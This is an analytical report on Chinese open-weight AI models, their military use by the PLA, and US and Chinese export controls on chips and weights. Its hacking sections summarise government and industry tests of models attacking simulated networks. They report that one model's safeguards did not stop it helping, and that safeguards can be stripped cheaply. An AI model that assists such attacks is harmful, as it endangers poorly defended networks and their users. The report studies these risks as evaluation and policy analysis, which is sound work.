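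The report's evidence only partly supports the comparison with Huawei equipment. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. To replace Huawei equipment, a telephone company had to send people up masts. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep using it after the developer changes its terms, as IANS points out. These companies depend on China more for future versions than for the ones they have. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Airbnb's assistant would still answer guests, but over a year or two it would fall behind competitors' assistants unless Airbnb found another supplier.

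The chairmen's security argument does not depend on the Huawei comparison. A model may contain faults or biases that ordinary tests miss, and adapted copies carry them into other products under new names. They also say that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model. In the autumn an attacker broke into several South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that free models help criminals, though a free American model of the same quality would help them just as much.

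The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, a common standard for tracing where a model came from, and systematic testing of Chinese models. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and more closely scrutinize American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories.

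### Replies, and an American alternative

When the committees extended their inquiry to DoorDash in the summer, Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) called the request "politically driven" and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, but the point about cost is fair, because the three companies would presumably have chosen American models if they had been as good for the money.

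Other replies accept that there is a problem but disagree about its cause. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that China was using state money to kill competition, as it had in other industries. Chan puts more weight on the quality of Chinese engineering and asks whether the talk of distillation is a distraction. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American focus on the most advanced models may be losing ground to a cheaper alternative. These explanations lead to different policies. Blocking false accounts would help if distillation is the main cause, but it would do little about a rival with capable engineers and patient investors.

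Kotasthane and colleagues, who write for readers in India, advise against relying on either US or Chinese models. They expect other developers to fill the gap if China closes its models, but they are unsure whether this would take a few months or as many as 18.

American companies have begun to release more open-weight models. OpenAI released two in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted it had been "on the wrong side of history". Nvidia has expanded its Nemotron family, partly because free models help it sell chips, and Thinking Machines, founded by a former OpenAI executive, released its first open-weight model in July 2026. Some of this work is duplicated, since American companies are spending money to match Chinese models they can already download for free. The chairmen would defend that spending as insurance against depending on foreign technology, and Huawei could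 have defended HarmonyOS the same way.

Openness appears to have reduced duplication inside China. The technology writer Kevin Xu argues that Chinese labs save money by building on each other's published models, while closed American companies each solve the same problems separately. Open models have so far brought investigations and accusations between the two governments, and little sign of trust. It is hard to say how much of this comes from openness, since a closed Chinese model as good as K3 would probably have worried Washington too.

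### Do chips still hold China back?

Reports in late November 2026 gave supporters of the controls some encouragement. According to Reuters and The Information, Z.ai had planned to release its next leading model, GLM-5.5, that month but now hoped to release it by the end of the year, and new American restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power, the interval between its leading models could grow from six months to 12 or more, which would put Kimi K4 in the middle of 2027. Cornelißen, who summarises both reports, notes that they rely entirely on unnamed insiders. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

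K3's success may be evidence of a gap in the controls, although many people had taken it as proof that Chinese companies could reach the frontier despite them. The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing K3, and Kratsios had already said in July that Moonshot was using some of Nvidia's most advanced chips in Thailand. If these accounts are right, K3 does not show that clever engineering can replace restricted chips, because Moonshot found a way to use them. That suggests closing the gap would hurt Moonshot.

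The delays are weaker evidence. The rule on remote access was due for publication on 19 November, too late to have caused much of the delay to a model planned for that month, unless data-centre owners had already begun turning Chinese customers away. Oracle had cancelled Tencent's lease of AI chips only a few weeks before. Software projects also run late for ordinary reasons, and Chinese companies that want more help from Beijing have an incentive to describe the controls as painful. The American companies were blocking distillation in the same months, so even if development did slow, it would be unclear whether the cause was a shortage of chips or reduced access to Claude's answers.

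Moonshot's next release should be more informative. If K4 appears around January 2027, six months after K3, and performs near the frontier, the new rule has either failed or not yet affected Moonshot's releases, since the company may have finished most of the training on rented chips before November. A summer release would fit the insiders' prediction, especially if other Chinese companies that rely on foreign data centres were also late and those with large stocks of chips at home were not.

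## Military use of openly released AI models

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can use for free the same Qwen models that Airbnb uses to answer guests, and PLA units have asked suppliers for Qwen and DeepSeek by name. Before Chinese models were good enough, researchers linked to the PLA experimented with an American model. Public records show many experiments and a growing number of purchases, but very little about what Chinese forces use in operations.

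### ChatBIT, an American model in Chinese military research

In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had turned Meta's Llama into a military tool called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the People's Liberation Army's leading research body, the Academy of Military Sciences, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). They took a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta had trained on a trillion tokens, and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to answer military questions and help gather intelligence from public sources.

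The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* describes low-rank adaptation, a method of adapting an existing model. Researchers leave the model's original weights unchanged, add small tables of new numbers to its layers, and train only those. This takes far less computing than the original training, but it requires access to the model's weights.

The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama. ChatBIT did better on two automatic scores of how closely a model's wording matches a reference text. It also correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. The figure of 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance, sometimes attributed to ChatBIT, comes from a claim about Vicuna. The comparison suggests that ChatBIT knew more about military subjects than another small model, but it does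 not show that ChatBIT could help an officer plan an operation.

Engineers at AVIC, a Chinese state aircraft maker, tried using Llama 2 to jam radar. Llama 2 chose the overall settings, and a second program, trained by trial and error, adjusted them as the enemy moved. In a simulation, adding Llama 2 raised the second program's jamming scores by roughly 25 to 31 per cent.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its rules, which banned military uses. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that 100,000 records could have achieved much when developers train models on trillions of tokens. But the researchers started with a model that Meta had already trained on a trillion tokens, so they needed only enough data to adapt it.

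Days later, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Until then, its ban had restrained American contractors, who had to respect the licence, but had not stopped the Chinese researchers. The American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, an adaptation for military planning and intelligence work. The announcement shows that American forces could get a tool built on open weights, but not how much they have used it. The Pentagon needs free models less than most armies do, because it can buy from the leading closed developers.

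### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Since 2025 most of the evidence has concerned Chinese models, and some of the research papers deserve little trust. A Reuters investigation published in The Jerusalem Post reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would have taken human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Forty-eight hours works out to about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too short for careful human work, and the claim doesn't cover whether the system's assessments were any good.

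*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) cites a paper that recommends DeepSeek for drones because it is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4. The full R1 model has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on a small drone, so the argument makes sense only for the much smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

Purchasing records are better evidence, because a unit that asks for a product usually intends to buy it. Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents from a six-month period in 2025 in which the PLA requested tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. These are small numbers for a purchasing site that posts around 25,000 notices a day, though the PLA presumably doesn't publish its most sensitive requests.

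The following examples come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and from the House investigation as reported in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model to run and adapt on a military office network |
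| March 2025 | DeepSeek | A cyber range, where staff practise on computer systems |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, and analysis of flight paths and images |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents on a network with no internet access |

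DeepSeek's best-known model of the size specified in the May 2025 request is an adaptation of Llama. The laboratory therefore probably wanted to run an American base model, retrained by a Chinese company, on American chips that the US government does not allow it to buy.

The March 2025 notice included requests for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees found the same two phrases in a notice dated 10 July, also for a cyber range using DeepSeek. The two notices may belong to one project, so counting them separately would be unwise.

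Notices are only requests, but Cheung and Lau also trace contracts. Private companies won most of them. Shanxi 100 Trust, a company from a coal-mining region that builds mainly on Huawei chips, won one of the biggest. Open weights probably helped companies like this one by letting them offer the PLA a product based on a leading model without first negotiating with its developer.

### What Chinese forces actually use

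In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can reportedly carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. The unveiling does not establish that the P60 has been deployed, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products it read about had been built. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek for hacking.

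The most direct evidence of use is for desk work. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Chinese police forces have also been trying it out, mostly to draft documents and do other basic tasks. Faster design work could matter a great deal over ten years, but it is harder to observe than a robot vehicle.

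Cheung and Lau call the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek "nascent" and report that some of its specialists have doubts. Authors at an army academy warned that one DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others worried that an enemy could manipulate a system based partly on open-source software. This worry is reasonable, because American analysts can download the same DeepSeek model and search for inputs that cause errors. The PLA's adapted version will behave somewhat differently, but a rival still learns more about it than about a model China had kept secret.

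### Z.ai and the Cyberspace Force

The House report's annex says that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited the Beijing headquarters of the developer Z.ai several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

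Downloading a company's published weights doesn't require a visit. If the bureau did get something from Z.ai, it was more likely help, early access or an unpublished model version, and a closed developer could supply any of these too. The annex is therefore weak evidence about openness, even if the committees are right about the channel.

Open release makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is working with a military or the military has simply downloaded its model. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. A PLA notice that names DeepSeek does not prove this, because the PLA can use the model without the company's involvement. But DeepSeek can't easily prove that it didn't help, and American officials who already distrust it have strong reason to assume that it did. Free release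 may therefore add to political tension even where it has added little to military power.

### How well open models hack

Hacking is the military use that outsiders can measure best, because they can build a fake network and let a model attack it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from mid-2026 for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little cybersecurity experience, and the eight hardest would usually take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

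AISI then tried the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, so it was almost seven months behind on this longer test. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

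These tests may slightly underestimate the open models, because AISI did not try to tune them for the work. They also overestimate how well every model would do against a defended network, since nobody was defending this one. The open models were cheaper to run. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

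AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3 together. It completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The later steps are harder, so the difference in steps understates how far K3 was behind the American models. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directed it to and gave it access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping.

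In October 2026 the security firm Irregular tested a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This result and the report that Z.ai's newest model could build exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview can both be true, because an exploit breaks through one flaw, while a whole attack also requires the model to navigate a network and follow a plan for hours. A military hacking unit already has people who can do that, so it may gain more from a model that builds good exploits than the results for unaided attacks suggest.

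### Moonshot removes hacking material

Moonshot said it tried to limit this risk before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, so that the release would not advance what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

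| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but left most of the improvement in place. Without them, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to improve.

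Removing the material from training is a stronger safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, because a user can undo the refusals but has to supply the missing knowledge, though a military with its own hackers could do so. To make the comparison, Moonshot also had to train a version that included the material, and the Chinese government could ask for it. There is no sign that it has, but the cuts restrain criminals and foreign governments more than they restrain Beijing. Anyone who finds the released model too weak can download DeepSeek's, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

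### Would the PLA have found a substitute?

In a 2024 Reuters interview reprinted by Profit, CSET analyst William Hannas said he did not see how the United States could keep China away from American AI.

Chinese researchers built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama, but they could have used another model if Meta had kept Llama private. Alibaba had published a Qwen model of about the same size in September 2023, the year before ChatBIT was reported. By 2025 the PLA was mostly requesting Chinese models anyway. If DeepSeek and Alibaba had never published their weights, the PLA could have bought private copies, or the government could have ordered the companies to hand over the weights.

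Chinese military researchers have also made use of closed American models. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, in which military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Many of these systems were small, specialised models that could run locally, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). This method, known as distillation, gave the researchers much the same thing that ChatBIT's makers had got from Llama, but did not require published weights.

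The substitute argument is weaker on time and cost. A government order can get one model to one headquarters, but every university, arms maker and small contractor can download an open model at once and try it without asking permission. The Decoder reports that three CSET researchers found the breadth and pace of the PLA's AI testing remarkable. Openness does not fully explain that, but it must have made some of the experiments cheaper. Contractors also don't each have to train a base model, though they may still repeat one another's work in adapting it.

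Openly released models have probably given China's armed forces speed more than any ability they could not otherwise have had. The armed forces also rely less on American models than they did in 2024, which Chinese officials welcome as "algorithmic sovereignty", but they still appear to rely on American chips. Reuters found that academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven other defence-linked universities mentioned Nvidia's A100 in 35 patent applications from the past two years, and Huawei's Ascend chips in 15. A colonel at the PLA university admitted in 2024 that American restrictions affected its AI research "to some degree".

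McFaul and Bresnick argue that because the PLA takes its best models from commercial developers, chip controls that slow those developers will also slow the PLA. They accept that procurement documents cannot show how widely the PLA uses the models or the chips. Their argument would also apply to closed Chinese models, but openness strengthens it slightly because the PLA can get each published improvement the same day.

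### Do smaller states gain more?

A country without a leading AI laboratory has fewer substitutes for a free model, so it has more to gain from one. Commey's formula for the effect of a release gives a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose a great power would find a substitute within six months on average and a small state within five years (both figures are invented). If both get equal use from the model, then a year after the release it has added about 0.14 units of expected capability to the great power and 0.82 to the small state. The great power gains more only if it gets more than about six times as much use from the model.

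For many military purposes, openly released AI models can probably widen the gap between great powers and small states. China's People's Liberation Army wants to use DeepSeek to sort through large amounts of intelligence and coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. An army with few satellites or drones has little data for a model to analyse and few vehicles for it to coordinate. The biggest open models also need a data centre. A small state can greatly improve its own capabilities and still fall further behind a great power that adapts the same model to a much larger force.

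Hacking is the most likely exception, since it needs little equipment beyond computers. A small intelligence service can run an open model privately, without a foreign supplier monitoring its use or cutting off access. This matters to a government that distrusts both Washington and Beijing. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, criticises international forums on AI for paying too little attention to such military uses, especially in Asia. But neighbouring countries and criminals can download the same model. Kimi K3 performed well enough to threaten small, poorly defended networks, many of which belong to small states.

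## Washington and Beijing move to control model weights

A small state or a criminal can download Kimi K3 because neither great power stopped Moonshot from publishing it. Washington had no authority over a Chinese company's release, and Beijing had the authority but allowed it. Both governments have nevertheless tried to control models as well as the chips that run them. Their written rules have been stricter for models that companies keep private than for models that companies release openly.

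### An American rule that exempted open models

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also put model weights under American export control for the first time. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). Companies based in the United States or in 18 partner countries would be largely exempt.

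The rule did not restrict open-weight models of any size. BIS judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being, and its regulations already excluded published software. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since guarding it would achieve little if a rival could download something better.

Suppose a Californian company had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wanted to run it for customers from a local firm's data centre in India. It would have needed a licence to keep the weights secret on guarded servers there, but not to publish them to the whole world, including the Chinese army. The Boston programmer with public and private folders of encryption code was in much the same position.

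The rule therefore gave developers a reason to publish, though probably a small one, because a leading closed model earns far more than a licence application costs. The exemption might have swayed an undecided company such as Meta, which makes its money from advertising. This was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

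The threshold would have affected American companies first. By Luong's figures, xAI's Grok 4 took five times as many operations as the rule allowed, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took less than a sixth of the limit.

### The order that switched off Fable

The United States went further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

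The Diffusion rule had controlled the weights, but foreigners could still have used a closed model over the internet. The June order treated that use as an export, even though the user receives only the model's answers. The order's legal basis was questionable because BIS had advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export.

The order hurt friendly countries more than it hurt China. According to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its models in China, so Chinese customers lost nothing they could openly buy, though the order may have obstructed companies that were using false accounts for distillation. But institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received Mythos to find weaknesses in their own software, and Japan soon suggested that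 it might turn to OpenAI instead. In the terms of Commey's model, Washington had withdrawn a tool from friendly defenders to deny it to adversaries, some of whom had other ways to get something similar.

Chinese developers saw an opportunity. Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and announced that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", and its shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday after the shutdown. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States, including capable open ones from China.

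It is harder to show that many of them switched. Z.ai's shares may have risen as much because of the new model as because of Anthropic's troubles. Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week before Gordon's article, but most of this popularity preceded the order, which came that Friday. Their lower price is a more obvious cause. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50, about 14 times as much.

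A Shenzhen government trade bulletin dated 6 July lists the Commerce Department's withdrawal of the order, so it was in force for at most 24 days. By then foreign customers had seen Washington switch off a product they relied on, which it could not do to a model running on their own machines. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and the founder of Upstage, a Korean AI company, called for as much self-reliance as possible. If other countries also develop their own models, they will duplicate a lot of work to protect themselves against an American decision to cut them off.

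### A summer of mixed signals

Ten days after the Shenzhen bulletin, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. The consultancy AKE Group reported in *China* (2026) that the release reopened a debate in Washington about whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips. Officials also discussed encouraging American open models to make Chinese ones less attractive, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, opposed new controls, warning in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture".

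The Chinese government, unlike American export law, could have kept K3's weights in China, and it was already considering new rules. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, discussed reports that the commerce ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about export controls, which might change how Chinese companies release weights. The firm described Beijing as trying to balance competitive models, security risks and its ability to control the technology.

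China's leaders kept praising openness in public. K3's release coincided with Xi Jinping's speech at the country's main AI conference, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026). In the speech, Xi called for encouraging open source. The Beijing Municipal Government promoted the model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Trivium's analysts read the speech as a commitment to open source combined with tighter supervision, and events in the autumn largely confirmed that reading.

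K3 probably did not prompt the drafting. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, dates the start to the first half of 2026. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told the account that officials kept adjusting the technical criteria as the industry advanced, and that the final draft reflected many of the companies' requests.

An earlier dispute had also exposed a gap in China's controls. Manus, a company that had developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. In the South Window magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 荣 (2026) credits this case with pushing China towards formal AI export controls. The fear,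 which had little to do with open release, was that a whole company could leave the country with its unpublished technology and pass into American ownership.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), issued Announcement No. 48 jointly with the science ministry. The announcement proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, with comments due by 15 November. It also required registration of exports of those technologies, starting immediately. News reports sometimes confused the two measures.

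| | Draft catalogue | Registration duty |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A proposal | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| What an exporter must do | Get a licence for restricted technology, and not export prohibited technology at all | Report the export on the ministry's website beforehand |
| What the ministry receives | An application it can grant or refuse | The parties, destination, technology, purpose and expected price |
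| When it ends | No fixed date | When the revised catalogue takes effect |

A company must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The foreign ownership or control condition would have covered Manus. The ministry can add other situations by notice, and the duty also covers exports that were under way on 16 October.

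Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI and the others biomedicine and solar power. Some of the controls depend on what the technology is for. The draft would prohibit exports of AI that automatically writes and mutates malicious code, and would restrict exports of AI that helps people find software flaws. According to 玉渊谭天, it would also prohibit exports of a model trained on what China classes as "core data", whatever the model's size, and restrict exports of one trained on "important data".

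For the core technology of large language models, the draft sets three thresholds, and 荣 reports that meeting any one of them is enough for the restriction to apply:

- training that took at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- performance among the ten best models in the world.

The first number is the one the Americans had used in January 2025. It may cover few Chinese models because of the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters on each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter used on that token. A model might have 2.8 trillion parameters but use only 50 billion at a time, and its developer might train it on 40 trillion tokens (the last two figures are invented). Training would then take 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about an eighth of the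 threshold, even though the model is well above the limit on parameters.

The third threshold covers the world's ten best models, so a Chinese developer close to the frontier would always be within the restriction, though a particular model would drop out as competitors overtook it. 荣 counts DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the ten, for example, although its 1.6 trillion parameters are too few to meet the second threshold. Developers may disagree about borderline cases, since different tests give different rankings.

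### What happens to open releases

The announcement excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This resembles the American published exclusion, but it leaves open what happens to a model that a company has not yet published. A spokesperson said in the ministry's question-and-answer statement that new open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, so a company could export almost as soon as it filed the paperwork. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summarises the treatment of models in the same way.

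Even with an automatic licence, a Chinese developer would have to notify the ministry each time it released a model above a threshold, whereas an American developer who publishes weights need not tell the Commerce Department. Beijing would learn about each release in advance and could later stop granting licences automatically. It also appears that a company could not use the automatic licence for anything in the prohibited category, such as a model trained on core data, because the catalogue permits no export of prohibited technology.

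The ministry also distinguished between a model's technology and its use. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the statement, the controls would not cover access through an app or website, lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device, or access through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions to a model on the developer's servers. The June order against Anthropic, by contrast, had covered remote access. The Chinese approach lets companies keep foreign customers while the weights stay in China.

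### Would Kimi K3 have needed a licence?

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it passes the second threshold. It very likely passes the third too, since AKE reports that independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several combined tests. A model has to pass only one threshold, so it does not matter whether K3 passes the first.

K3 would therefore count as restricted technology, but its weights were public before the ministry issued the draft. 荣 concludes that the new rules would not in substance restrict the open versions of K3 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. If the catalogue had been in force in July, whether the rules restricted K3 would have depended on how Moonshot chose to supply it.

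| What Moonshot does with K3 | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers access through an app, website or API | No licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, granted automatically |
| Installs unpublished weights on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse |
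| Leaves weights online that it has already published | Outside the controls |

Between 16 July and the planned publication of the weights on 27 July, Moonshot could have sold access to K3 without permission. Publishing the weights would have required a licence, which Moonshot would have received on filing. Officials would have had discretion only over a private sale of the weights.

The draft therefore repeats the Diffusion rule's incentive to publish weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but Baidu keeps it closed, so the exemption for public technology does not apply, as 荣 points out. To install ERNIE on a Jakarta bank's own machines, Baidu would need an ordinary licence. If it published the weights, the bank could install the model itself. This incentive may matter more to Chinese companies than it did to American ones, because the price war at home makes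 foreign customers valuable and many of those customers do not want to send data to China.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the more awkward case because Moonshot published its weights in early November, after the announcement. Moonshot needed no licence, since the catalogue was still a draft. But the duty to register was in force, the model is as large as K3, and publishing weights under a licence that foreigners can use looks like licensing technology for use abroad. 玉渊谭天 had reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licences. This suggests that officials expect registration before a large open release, and that registration takes days. The account has an interest in reassuring people, but its report appeared only six days after the announcement, so its claim about timing is plausible.

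ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open a previously closed market.

The comment period ended on 15 November. By early December the ministries appear not to have published a final catalogue, so the thresholds remain proposals and the duty to register continues. The common phrase "China's AI ban" is wrong about the open models that most foreign developers use, though it is closer to the truth about unpublished weights and chip design.

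### Washington bars Chinese AI from civilian agencies

In October the US government also ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry replied on 20 October that the order was discriminatory and stretched the idea of national security too far, and it promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

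The order probably costs those companies little, since an agency that downloads free weights pays the developer nothing. It makes more sense as a way to limit dependence and hidden faults. But a ban on "products and services" is hard to apply when an American supplier adapts a Chinese model and sells it under its own name, as Anysphere did with Composer 2, because the agency might not know what it had bought.

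No general ban on private use seems to have followed by early December, so Airbnb and DoorDash could keep using their models. On 20 November the two House chairmen were still recommending that Washington keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which they probably would not have done if the October order already covered those users.

In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, on the ground that Moscow might exploit it. The department could try to use the same power against published model weights, but they would be harder to control. The Kaspersky ban covered sales and updates, and customers who kept the old software broke no law. Someone who publishes weights has already delivered the whole product. A ban on downloading them would have to apply to thousands of American programmers,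 and it would raise the unsettled question of whether weights count as speech.

### What governments can still restrict after release

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers have published weights and lost control of them, but only at the right chokepoints, most obviously hardware.

Even in compact form, K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 18 of them. Engineers usually buy the chips in groups of eight, so a small organisation would need 24, as well as memory for each user's text. That is too expensive for most individuals, but a company, an army or a prosperous criminal group could easily afford it.

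The November rule limits remote access to about 750 H100s, enough to run roughly 31 such copies of K3. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad could therefore run K3 for many users while staying below the limit, but the same limit seriously hinders training K3's successor. Chip controls do more to slow the development of new models than to restrict the use of those already released, and they work best if governments act before release.

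Washington could also forbid American cloud platforms to host Chinese models. Most businesses will not buy 24 chips to run a model themselves and would rather pay a company to run it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes a source who expects large American platforms such as Databricks to offer K3, and notes that Moonshot can keep selling access itself even when others host the model. A ban would reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States and, to a lesser degree, in Europe, but Chinese users have Chinese hosts. It would protect Americans from dependence on Chinese models, but it would not take any capability from China.

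A government can also restrict what the developer has not published, including training data, training methods and engineers' private help. Announcement No. 48 mostly targets these. Beijing's strongest leverage over foreign users is its control over the next version, which the ministry will hear about first. If relations worsened, China could end automatic approval of open releases. That would damage its companies' reputation abroad, and customers notice quickly, as Washington learned in June.

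### Rivalry or shared risk?

Each government describes its controls as protection. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's position that the draft revision is routine, targets no country, and guards against losing control of technologies or their improper spread. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the same draft as a move in Beijing's competition with Washington.

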